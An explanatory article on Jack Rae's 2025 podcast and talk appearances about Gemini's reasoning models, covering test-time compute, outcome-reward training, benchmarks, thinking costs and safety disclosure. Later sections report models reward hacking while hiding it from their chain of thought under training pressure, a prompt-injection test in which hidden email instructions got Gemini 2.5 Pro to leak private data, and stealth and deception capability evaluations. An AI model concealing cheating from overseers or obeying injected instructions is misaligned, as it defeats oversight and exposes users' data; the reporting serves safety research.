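# Jack Rae's podcast and interview appearances on Gemini reasoning

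## What is a thinking model, and why did Rae say it works?

Jack Rae is an artificial-intelligence researcher who led the work on "thinking" in Gemini, Google's family of large language models, until he moved to Meta in the middle of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, in the staff memo that Fortune (2025) published, also credited him with technical leadership of Gemini's pretraining and with Gopher and Chinchilla, two earlier language models. In the first half of 2025 Rae explained in public, on five occasions, why models that write out their reasoning give better answers:

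- 24 February: Google AI: Release Notes' *Developing Google DeepMind's Thinking Models* (2025), an episode of Google's own podcast, with Logan Kilpatrick of Google as host.
- 17 March: Unsupervised Learning's *Google Researchers Noam Shazeer and Jack Rae on Scaling Test-time Compute*, a podcast that Jacob Effron hosts with other partners at the investment firm Redpoint. Shazeer, the other guest, co-invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.
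- 5 April: The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, a long podcast interview with Nathan Labenz, which Google's press team approached him to arrange.
- April: a short interview with MIT Technology Review, around the release of Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Mid-2025: *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, an 18-minute talk to software developers at the AI Engineer World's Fair, with no interviewer.

The Cognitive Revolution interview and the World's Fair talk have full transcripts, so they are the most reliable sources for quoting Rae. The Release Notes episode came out a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro and is about Flash Thinking, an experimental predecessor. The same podcast later covered the Gemini 2.5 launch, but the guest was Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini models (Google, *Listen to our podcast episode all about Gemini 2.5*, 2025).

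A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and other data. A thinking model, or reasoning model, is trained further to write intermediate text before it answers. This text is called the chain of thought, though Rae also calls it thoughts or thinking tokens. Rae told Kilpatrick that the point of such a model is to "compose knowledge to a specific scenario that may be novel or unseen", a remark quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Google DeepMind's Thinking Models*.

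### The fixed-compute argument

At the World's Fair, Rae described the history of language models as a series of bottlenecks. In 1948 Claude Shannon built a model from hand-calculated statistics of which word follows which, but lacked the data and machines to go further. Google's systems of the 2000s had both, with statistics over trillions of tokens, but the storage they needed grew exponentially with context length, so they could take in only a few words at a time. Recurrent neural networks compressed the earlier text into a fixed-size state and lost some of the information. Attention, the mechanism inside transformers, keeps the earlier text available and picks out the relevant parts at each step. By 2024, Rae said, the bottleneck was test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a single request, as opposed to the computation used in training.

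Take a model that answers at once. The request becomes tokens, the tokens pass up through the layers of the network, and out comes the first token of the answer. The number and size of the layers never change, so the model does the same work at that step for a question about the capital of France as for one about an open conjecture. (Longer requests and longer answers do cost more in total. What stays fixed is the work per token, and so the work available before the answer begins.)

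A larger model does more computation. Rae objects that it does so for every token of every request, including easy ones, and that the available range is too small. He says users "might want to be able to think a thousand or a million times" on a hard problem. The conference's write-up of his talk presents that range as something users might want, not as a measured improvement. Rae already had evidence that a larger model can perform worse. According to AI Engineer's *Jack Rae*, he co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, in which a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about the same training budget.

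Thinking adds a loop in which the model writes a token, takes it in along with everything before it, and runs the whole network again, repeating this thousands or tens of thousands of times before the answer starts. Each pass can build on what the previous passes wrote. The model's own output determines when the thinking ends, so training can teach it how long to think. The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), makes the same argument in a few lines.

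Google does not disclose how large Gemini is, so the following numbers are only an illustration. A dense network, one that uses all its parameters on every token, needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. With 100 billion parameters that comes to

- $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations for one token,
- $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations for 10,000 thinking tokens.

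The network would need $10^{15}$ parameters, ten thousand times as many, to match the second figure in a single pass. The estimate leaves out the computation used for attention, which grows with the length of the text. It also doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 very well, since those models are sparse mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any one token.

One model of that sparse kind with published figures is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 together with the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. According to appendices that DeepSeek added later, R1 writes an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics competitions, which by the same rule is about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations. The variation around that average matters most for Rae's argument.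 Without anyone setting the lengths by hand, R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and it tended to use fewer than 100 for a question like 1 + 1.

Users can now also adjust how long a model reasons. Willison (2026) gave one Gemini 4 model the same drawing task at two reasoning levels, and it produced 5,311 output tokens at one and 31,477 at the other.

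Rae's picture of the older models is simplified. An ordinary chatbot usually writes some working when it answers a mathematics problem, so it loops too, only less. On the same competition problems, DeepSeek found that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model without a thinking stage, wrote 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7%, while R1 solved 61.8%. Running such a model many times doesn't help much. On AIME 2024, a hard American high-school competition, GPT-4o got 9.3% right on a single try, and 13.4% when DeepSeek sampled 64 answers and took the most common one. R1 got 79.8% on a single try. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, but it does suggest that extra tokens are of little help to a model that hasn't learned to use them.

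### Training by outcome

Rae said that a model learns to use them through reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The model attempts many tasks and gets a positive or negative reward depending on whether it solved each one.

In symbols, let $q$ be a question, $z$ the thoughts, $a$ the answer, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. Let $R(q,a)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training looks for the parameters that maximise

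$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\ (z,a)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(q,a)\big],$$

the expected reward over questions and over the thoughts and answers that the model happens to sample. The thoughts $z$ do not appear inside $R$. Nothing grades them directly; they matter only through the answers they lead to.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one question and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25. Subtract it from each attempt's own reward, and the correct attempts carry a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The update then follows

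$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i,a_i\mid q), \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar r,$$

which makes every token of the two correct attempts somewhat more likely in future, and every token of the six wrong ones somewhat less likely. DeepSeek's version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns the weights into about +1.73 and −0.58. It limits how far a single update can move the model, and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy.

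Rae told the World's Fair audience that the model can "back-propagate" the reward signal through the loop of thinking, which is a loose description. Picking a token is a discrete choice, and a mark of right or wrong is not a smooth function of the text, so no gradient runs from the reward back through the thoughts. Standard policy-gradient methods, which include the formula above, only make the sampled tokens more or less likely. This is cruder than Rae's phrase implies, because a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Training separates the two only over many attempts.

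If all eight attempts fail, the mean is zero, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore has to start from a model that already succeeds occasionally.

It is unclear how closely Gemini follows this scheme, because Google has not published its full training method. The Gemini Team reports using more computing power for reinforcement learning than in earlier generations, and focusing on "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards". So the feedback comes partly from checkable answers and partly from models.

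### What came out of it

"We weren't really sure this would work," Rae said of the early experiments. The team didn't know how much structure it would have to build into the reasoning stage. He showed his audience a chain of thought from one of those runs, which he called a "historical artifact", on a problem about predicting integers. The model wrote down a hypothesis, tested it, wrote that the formula did not hold, and tried another approach. Nobody had prescribed those steps, and he said the team was "truly blown away". He also told Labenz that the team had hoped self-correction and the exploration of different ideas would emerge, but didn't know whether they could until it saw them.

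That is a single example, which Rae chose for a slide. Better public evidence comes from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a sister model to R1. It was about as simple a test of outcome reward as anyone had published. DeepSeek took a pretrained model, skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples, and applied reinforcement learning directly. The reward came from simple rules. One checked answers by matching the final result in mathematics or running test cases on code, and another checked that the model had put its thinking between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because a model trained this heavily tends to find and exploit the judge's flaws.

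Over thousands of training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and a majority vote over 64 samples brought it to 86.7%. This is a much cleaner comparison than GPT-4o against R1, because the pretrained model is the same before and after. The responses grew longer during training without anyone asking for length. In later appendices, DeepSeek counts words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the output and finds five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

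Rae said that these habits, which nobody programs in, are already in the pretraining data. In essays and online discussions, people often explain how they are going to solve a problem or why they are writing what they write, so the pretrained model has seen many examples of reasoning. That is why, he said, one could get some reasoning out of older models just by asking them to think step by step. This also fits the 15.6% score before any reinforcement learning, since a model that is right about one time in six already produces plenty of successes to reinforce.

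Rae doubted that paying people to write down their thoughts would help even more. He said people find it hard to transcribe their thoughts faithfully ("It's a pretty latent thing"), and that in his experience, reasoning they record on instruction is much less valuable than reasoning they write down of their own accord. Labenz had tried something similar when building AI applications. He told experts to "staple your pants to the chair" and record their thinking as they worked, but found it very hard to get them to do it. Rae did want more records of the intermediate calculations and actions behind a piece of work, as distinct from the inner monologue.

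For training, Rae favours "whatever the simplest recipe that leads to the model", with as few assumptions as possible about what good reasoning looks like, though he described this to Labenz as a leaning. His team also explored human data and synthetic data from other models, and in the end used whatever worked best. DeepSeek didn't stay with the simplest recipe either. R1-Zero's thoughts were hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 the company first fine-tuned on a few thousand worked examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning.

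### Why it seemed sudden

Labenz opened his interview by asking why something as simple as R1-Zero worked now but hadn't years earlier. He assumed that many people had tried it.

Rae replied that it had been working for a while. Gemini had relied more and more on reinforcement learning with checkable answers for at least a year, and Google had shipped models that benefited from it before the thinking project began. He said internal measurements showed "almost like scarily predictable improvement" in capabilities, and he compared the trend to Moore's Law. No single change made the difference. Occasionally, progress reaches a level that outsiders notice, and he thought DeepSeek's paper had been such a moment for many of them.

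Google has not published those internal curves, so outsiders cannot check how smooth they are. R1-Zero's published curve rises steadily, but it covers one training run, and Rae was talking about a year or more of successive recipes. His chronology sounds less gradual than his theory. Google assembled the groups working on thinking in September or October 2024. Within "a month or so" they had what felt to them like "modeling breakthroughs", and in December they shipped a first experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both accounts can be true if reinforcement learning had been improving slowly for a long time and the thinking stage then gave it much more to work with, but that is a guess, and Rae did not put it that way.

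OpenAI also released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Rae did not name o1 as the reason his group came together. When Labenz asked why every lab had arrived at the same idea at once, Rae said that researchers now pick up on "even very small bits of information" about what is improving a model, and that people and computing power then flood in. o1 was very likely one of those bits. He said Google could move fast because it was already comfortable applying reinforcement learning to language models.

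Labenz also asked about R1, recalling that DeepSeek had tried reinforcement learning on smaller models and "basically couldn't get it to work". Rae found this "completely valid". He said such training is much harder than people realise, and compared it to pretraining six years earlier, when a 100-billion-parameter model could fail in countless ways and the craft was close to alchemy. When five things are broken at once, he explained, a team may fix one, see no change and lose heart. The method starts to work well only after several rounds of fixes.

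Labenz's summary was a little too strong for the January version of the paper. DeepSeek had run more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters, which reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, about the same as another reasoning model of that size. That result was disappointing compared with the 72.6% the same small model reached when DeepSeek simply trained it on text written by R1. The later appendices support Labenz better. In them, DeepSeek describes early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, whose responses became longer and repetitive with no meaningful improvement.

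DeepSeek says the starting model has to be large and capable enough, which is a different explanation from Rae's five faults. But size can't be the only factor, because the same appendices report a success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. DeepSeek chose it because it came out before o1 and so could not have picked up the habit from another reasoning model's output. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally tuned version of the same model. A small model with enough training in mathematics probably gets enough answers right to learn from the rewards. It is harder to say whether Rae's explanation also holds, since he did not tell Labenz what the five faults were.

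## How did Rae and his colleagues judge whether the models were good and safe?

Rae's main evidence at the World's Fair was a chart of successive Gemini releases. The horizontal axis showed the test-time compute each model used per problem on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis showed performance in mathematics, code and some science. 2.0 Flash Experimental, a non-thinking model that Google launched in December 2024, was on the far left, and the first released version of 2.5 Pro was on the right. Performance rose with compute, and Rae concluded that "test-time scaling is working empirically".

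On a logarithmic axis, each step to the right multiplies the compute instead of adding to it. If the points lie on a straight line, the score $s$ depends on compute $C$ as

$$s = a + b\log_{10} C,$$

so a gain of $\Delta$ points means multiplying the compute by $10^{\Delta/b}$. Suppose that ten times the compute buys 10 points (an invented slope, since Rae didn't give one). Going from 60% to 70% then costs ten times as much, and going from 60% to 80% costs a hundred times as much. A line that looks like steady progress can hide a steep bill.

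The chart also can't show how much of the progress came from thinking. As noted in the conference's write-up of the talk, the chart compares launches and doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of other improvements. 2.5 Pro is in a larger class of model than Flash, and its training data run to January 2025, while the 2.0 models' data end in June 2024.

A fairer test keeps the model fixed and changes only the thinking. The Gemini Team did this for its technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, by varying the thinking budget, a developer's limit on how many tokens the model may spend on thinking. It reports significantly higher accuracy with larger budgets, but only as a chart. Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* has exact scores for two smaller models with thinking off and on:

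| Test | Flash-Lite, off | Flash-Lite, on | Flash, off | Flash, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.8% | 63.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 66.7% | 78.3% | 82.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 33.7% | 34.3% | 41.1% | 55.4% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 26.7% | 27.1% | 44.0% | 56.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions, many fields) | 5.1% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 11.0% |

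Thinking improves the results on every line, but by very different amounts. On AIME, it cuts both models' errors by about 27%. On the two coding tests, it adds almost nothing to Flash-Lite's scores but 13 or 14 points to Flash's. This somewhat supports Rae's remark that thinking and the older ways of improving a model have a "multiplicative effect", at least for code, where thinking helps the stronger model far more.

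The table also shows how a comparison across releases can mislead readers into crediting test-time compute with the whole improvement. On AIME 2025, the older 2.0 Flash scored 29.7%, according to the Gemini Team. The newer Flash scored 61.6% with thinking off and 72.0% with it on, so about three quarters of the improvement was there before the model used its thinking stage. Thinking may still account for more than the remaining quarter, because the newer model may have learned better habits from the same reinforcement learning, and it can write some working into its answer even with thinking off.

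Nobody outside Google can repeat the experiment on 2.5 Pro, the rightmost model on Rae's chart, because developers can't turn its thinking off. The lowest thinking budget they can set is 128 tokens.

### The Olympiad figures

Rae's other evidence was the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day contest of six problems that require full proofs. He said the best model in January 2025 had "completely negligible performance" on it, 2.5 Pro was at about the 50th percentile of participants, and Deep Think reached the 65th. Deep Think is a high-compute mode that runs several long chains of thought in parallel and combines them.

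Deep Think's 65th percentile result means it did better than about 65% of the contestants, who are some of the best young mathematicians in America. On a hard exam, that can take far fewer than 65% of the marks. Google's published scores for the 2025 problems were 34.5% for 2.5 Pro and 49.4% for Deep Think, or roughly 14 and 21 out of 42 points.

MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had human judges grade the same six problems. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of about 24% for 2.5 Pro and less than 5% for every other model in the study. These results support Rae's description of the earlier models' scores as "negligible", as well as the jump to 2.5 Pro. The 2.5 Pro score is about ten points lower than Google's figure, perhaps because Google had updated the model in between, or because graders have some discretion in marking proofs. In his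 talk, Rae does not specify the grading, the number of attempts or the compute behind his percentiles.

The contest took place in March 2025, two months after 2.5 Pro's pretraining data cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have learned the solutions in pretraining. This is harder to rule out for most public tests.

### Benchmarks that stop working

Rae and Shazeer discussed benchmarks early in their conversation on Unsupervised Learning. The following views come from a machine-made summary of the episode on the site TubeGraph, which doesn't separate the speakers, so they may not all be Rae's. Models quickly saturate a benchmark, scoring so close to the top that the results no longer distinguish them, and a test that looked challenging can become trivial within months. Leaked questions are useless for testing a model that has learned them. Mathematics in particular needs harder tests, at a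 level between competition exams and useful scientific work.

In the quick-fire round, one of them called ARC-AGI overhyped. ARC-AGI is a set of abstract grid puzzles that François Chollet designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The speaker argued that such puzzles don't inspire researchers much, and that working on them can bring progress in a niche without bringing AGI closer. This is an argument about where to spend effort, and a model that fails puzzles most people can solve still has a weakness.

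It is hard to rule out that test questions leaked into a model's training data. The Gemini Team filtered its training data for runs of words that overlapped with test questions, and added checks for similar meaning, which can catch paraphrased questions. It also tested its models on HiddenMath, an unpublished internal set of problems. On the hard part of that set, scores rose from 44.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 80.5% for 2.5 Pro. On the public AIME 2025, they rose from 17.5% to 88.0%. The gain on HiddenMath is smaller, partly because 1.5 Pro started higher, but it is too large to be explained mainly by leaked questions.

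The same team complained in mid-2025 that new tests were becoming slower and more expensive to make. Humanity's Last Exam had paid experts up to $5,000 for a question. 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% on that exam, and the Gemini Team thought it still had "significant headroom". In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which 2.5 Pro didn't have.

Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score on its top tier was about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

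Google researchers have since tried the opposite approach. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five answers in a row right with probability $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$. Real errors aren't independent, but the arithmetic shows how a model with a nearly perfect score can be unreliable over a long task.

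Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. A model that misreads a picture can reason carefully and at length from the wrong description. These results limit what anyone can conclude from Rae's chart, which covered mathematics, code and science.

A benchmark result also has to include the amount of compute used. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, argues in the Web Directions talk *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* that GPT-3, from 2020, couldn't make use of more test-time compute. One score was enough to describe a model like that. A thinking model's score changes with its compute budget, so a league table with one number per model leaves out most of its scores.

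Rae also discussed the future of evaluation with Kilpatrick. The show notes of Google AI: Release Notes list it as the last chapter, but neither the notes nor the press report on the episode includes his argument.

### Users as testers

Rae was more forthcoming about learning from users, whose experience revealed two problems that a mathematics benchmark would not have found. According to Analytics India Magazine, he told Kilpatrick that he had not realised how much the 32,000-token context limit on Flash Thinking would restrict people until he contacted academics using the model in their research. Another user had to change some code to switch from ordinary Flash to Flash Thinking, a problem he then worked to fix. After receiving such feedback over the holidays, Google released an updated model in January 2025.

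Users' impressions can also mislead a developer. Labenz told Rae on The Cognitive Revolution that he had pasted a research code base of 400,000 tokens into 2.5 Pro and was amazed by how well it understood the material, though he admitted he had no strong benchmarks to support this. In one of the Gemini Team's own tests, a model has to pick out the right one of eight similar items in a long text. 2.5 Pro scored 58.0% on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4% at a million. On a different retrieval test at a million tokens, it scored 69.8%. Labenz may well have been right about his code base, which was less than half as long as the million-token texts, but a developer could learn little from his experience about which details the model would miss in another code base.

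Visitors to LMArena compare two anonymous answers and vote, and the site computes ratings like those in chess. 2.5 Pro gained 122 points over 1.5 Pro, which by the standard chess formula means that voters would prefer its answer about 67% of the time. A June 2025 update added another 24 points, which means that voters would prefer it to the previous version about 53% of the time. *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605* quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who announced that gain together with improvements to the "style and the structure of responses", so some of those votes may have gone to better formatting.

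### What thinking costs

The other measure of a thinking model is whether its answers justify the amount of thinking it does. Rae said at the World's Fair that there were examples of Gemini "over thinking on tasks", and that the team was working on it.

Google's first remedy was to let developers set a limit on the model's reasoning. Doshi (2025) announced budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash*. The model stops before reaching the limit if it rates the question as simple. In Doshi's examples, translating "thank you" into Spanish needs little reasoning, calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice needs some, and calculating the bending stress in a loaded steel beam needs a lot.

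Turning thinking on made output tokens about six times as expensive. Fast Feed's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash introduces ‘thinking budgets’ that cut AI costs* lists $0.60 per million without thinking and $3.50 with it. The full headline puts the cut at 600%, but going from $3.50 to $0.60 is a cut of 83%. Google later charged $2.50 either way, according to Google DeepMind's table, so developers who never wanted thinking paid over four times as much per token as before.

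Google bills for a model's thoughts as well as its answer, at a single price per token. A 500-token answer costs $0.00125 without thinking and $0.01375 with 5,000 thinking tokens, eleven times as much. Developers need some idea of when that is worth paying, but Rae told MIT Technology Review that it was hard to draw the boundary around the tasks that suit thinking. Judging by the Flash-Lite scores, thinking is well worth paying for in competition mathematics but close to a waste of money on the code tests, even though most people would call both reasoning.

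Google reduced some of this waste. In May 2025 it announced that an updated 2.5 Flash used 20–30% fewer tokens, as Slashdot's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Models Gain "Deep Think" Reasoning* reported. But the problem continued with Gemini 3 Pro. Android Authority (2025) found Google testing a way for users to stop that model from thinking and switch to a faster one, since simple questions could take longer and use more tokens than they needed.

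Rae had praised the thinking budget as "a much more granular slider" than a choice between a few model sizes. Gemini 3 replaced it with a few named settings. Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, lists minimal, low, medium and high, though not every model offers all four, and even "minimal" doesn't guarantee that thinking is off. The budget was inexact, since a model could overshoot or undershoot it. Rae had also said that he wanted thinking to adapt by itself, without developers spending much energy on tuning it. The levels fit that aim better than the slider did, but they give developers less fine-grained control.

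### The missing model card

Google released 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental" and without a model card (a developer's published account of a model's tests, limits and safety findings). Labenz, who called it a system card, told Rae that listeners would be upset if he didn't ask where it was.

Rae replied that experimental releases were meant to get real feedback and don't necessarily come with "all the artifacts like system cards". He said there would be a card when the model became generally available. Labenz then asked whether all the safety testing was done. Rae described an extensive process, probably at an "unprecedented level" for the industry, with policy teams, safety teams and a lot of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But he added that experimental models may get a different tier of testing, without explaining how the tiers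 differed, and that public feedback was a useful part of the process. Relying on users to discover that a model is dangerous is riskier than relying on them to discover that a context limit is too small.

Labenz also asked about outside testers and suggested Apollo Research, Haize Labs and METR. Rae confirmed that Google worked with external red-teamers but wouldn't name them. He thought past technical reports had acknowledged them, though he said he would have to check.

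The card came earlier than he had promised. Google published a first version in mid-April, about three weeks after the release and two months before general availability. It was short and drew criticism. In TechCrunch's *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* (2025), Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy objected that it was too sparse, and came too long after the public got the model, to verify whether Google was keeping its commitments. It didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's procedure for catching dangerous capabilities. A longer version at the end of April included results from the framework's tests, and the full technical report followed in June, with general availability.

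That report is far more informative. The Gemini Team tested 2.5 Pro's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to hack, to automate AI research and to deceive its overseers. It found that the model reached none of the framework's critical levels but did cross an alert threshold for hacking, which Google sets well below the critical level as an early warning. A model reaches the critical level for hacking if it cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more. Google thought a revised model might do so within months, and said it was testing more often and speeding up its countermeasures.

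2.5 Pro solved 6 of 12 hard hacking challenges, at the level of an experienced professional. The team counted a challenge as solved if any one of 30 to 50 attempts succeeded. A model with a 5% chance of success on each of 50 independent attempts would meet this standard 92% of the time. The standard is the reverse of the one in *Humanity's First Exam*, and it makes sense because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

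In tests of deception, 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 challenges that required acting without raising suspicion and 2 of 11 that required understanding and using its own situation. The team took this as evidence that the model couldn't seriously undermine human control. Leaking private data was a more immediate risk. In a simulated email account, attackers hid instructions in a message for the model to read, and the best attack got 2.5 Pro to send out private data in 63.8% of cases, even after Google had trained it to resist.

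The report doesn't name the outside testers either. It describes them as civil society and commercial organisations, which Google paid for their time. They tested the preview of 6 May, not the version the public was using when Rae spoke to Labenz or the final version.

TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reported that 60 British parliamentarians from several parties had signed an open letter to Google DeepMind in August 2025, organised by the campaign group PauseAI. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had promised to publish how they assess the risks of their most capable models and to explain what part outsiders such as governments play. The signatories argued that Google broke this promise by releasing 2.5 Pro without those details. Rae's defence had depended on the model being experimental, but the signatories argued that this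 label doesn't change the obligation once anyone can use the model.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that 2.5 Pro had gone through rigorous checks. It also told TIME that the testers Rae had declined to name included Apollo Research, which Labenz had guessed, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model too, but Google said it gave the institute access only after the March release.

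## Should a model's written reasoning be shown, trained or trusted?

In April 2025, Google displayed Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought along with its answers, so users could do some checking of their own. When Labenz asked on The Cognitive Revolution whether this was the full, unmodified text, Rae said it was, both in the Gemini app and in AI Studio, Google's web tool for developers. They then discussed whether a developer should train on that text or rely on it. Most of Rae's public comments on AI safety come from that conversation.

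### Raw thoughts and summaries

Rae said of displaying the model's reasoning, "It's not clear what the best thing to do honestly is." He said people liked seeing the raw tokens, but the text could be verbose and a summary might be more useful. He also mentioned an experiment in NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, that laid thoughts out as a graph for users to explore.

OpenAI had chosen to hide its models' raw thoughts. Labenz said most people took this as a competitive move, since rivals could train their own models on the text, but that it hadn't given OpenAI a lasting advantage. Rae agreed that preventing copying may have been one of several motives. Some people had worried that showing thoughts would force a company to train them to look "really nice to users", which might encourage deceitful thoughts. Others thought visible thoughts were great for understanding how a model formed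 its answer. Rae couldn't say how Google had weighed these points. He said the safety team, researchers and leaders such as Demis Hassabis had a say in each release, but "this isn't something I weigh in on".

Google changed course about seven weeks later, when it introduced thought summaries at its developer conference in May. A blog post also titled *Gemini 2.5* presented them as "more transparency". Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) added in *Gemini API I/O updates* that the summaries would replace the raw thoughts in AI Studio. Developers who called Gemini from their own software had received no raw thoughts for months and now at least got a summary, but those who worked in AI Studio lost access to them.

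The second group complained on Google's developer forum, in a thread called *Massive Regression*. VentureBeat quoted one user who could no longer "accurately diagnose any issues" without the raw text. One reply from Google there conceded that the summaries lacked the "depth and nuance" people needed for debugging. In another, reported by TechIssuesToday, Logan Kilpatrick explained that Google produces the summary afterwards and the model still reasons with its full thoughts, so the change couldn't have made the answers worse. He said very few people read thoughts in the Gemini app, but developers had a good case, and he could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement" as models did more of their work while reasoning.

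So far they haven't become one for Gemini. According to Google's current developer guide, the interface returns only the final output by default. Each thought comes with an encrypted signature representing the model's reasoning state, which developers can send back so the model can continue from it. A readable summary is optional and sometimes empty. In the guide's sample response to a logic puzzle, the model uses 297 tokens for thoughts and 171 for the answer, and the developer sees at most a summary of the thoughts.

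An outsider who wants to check Gemini's reasoning now has to trust both that the summary matches the thoughts and that the thoughts match the computation. But hiding the raw thoughts from customers also removes the pressure Rae described to make them presentable. Google's staff may therefore have a more accurate record of the model's reasoning to read, provided training doesn't distort it in some other way.

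### Rewarding the thoughts

Rae called the chain of thought a "scratch space" where the model works out how to give an accurate, safe and factual response. The text may go round in circles or look useless in places, but if the answers are much better for it, he said, "one philosophy is that you should just let it do that". This approach fits with outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer.

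Rae's team noticed that Gemini usually thought in English even when the question was in another language, and that it did well on those questions. They debated whether this was a bad experience for users or a useful habit to leave alone. The first Flash Thinking model also tended to break down every problem in the same formulaic way. Rae wanted to change that, mainly because a model that always follows the same template probably isn't getting the most from its thinking compute.

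DeepSeek was stricter about language. After R1-Zero mixed several languages in its thoughts, the company directly rewarded R1's thoughts for the proportion of words in the target language, and accepted slightly lower scores in return for readable text. Labenz asked whether rewarding thoughts directly should be taboo. He cited OpenAI's finding, published in March 2025, that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead to a model that still cheats but no longer writes about it.

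The training formula shows why this can happen. Rewarding the thoughts $z$ as well as the outcome adds a second term,

$$J'(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(q,a) + \lambda\, S(z)\big],$$

where $S$ scores the thoughts and $\lambda$ sets how much that score counts. If $S$ penalises any mention of cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. The second term is the same in both cases, and the first may even favour the model that cheats.

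Labenz had to ask Rae twice about training a model's written reasoning. The first time, Rae talked about experimental releases and learning from users. Labenz then pointed out that a developer could reward thoughts for being readable, avoiding repetition or leaving out talk of cheating, and asked whether Rae saw a strong taboo against this or thought there was a safe way to do it. Rae replied that if Google was going to show thoughts, it wanted them to be "interpretable and faithful to the computation that the model is taking". He said Google "probably" didn't want training objectives that would "encourage things like deceit".

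This commits Rae to very little, since hardly anyone sets out to reward deceit. The penalty in OpenAI's paper targeted cheating, and the concealment was a side effect. Rae may have meant to rule out any objective that turns out to encourage deceit, whatever its purpose, but then a developer would need to know before training whether an objective would do so. His answer also leaves open whether to reward readability, as DeepSeek did, or brevity. And he tied his wish for faithful thoughts to showing them to users, but in May of that year Google stopped showing the raw thoughts.

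Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), has since provided evidence of the side effect in one of Google's own models. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the thoughts. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (earning the reward without properly doing the task) became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%.

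If the 26% fairly measures the increase in hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled ($1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$), while openly described ones fell by about a tenth. Someone who read only the thoughts would have concluded that the model was behaving slightly better. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

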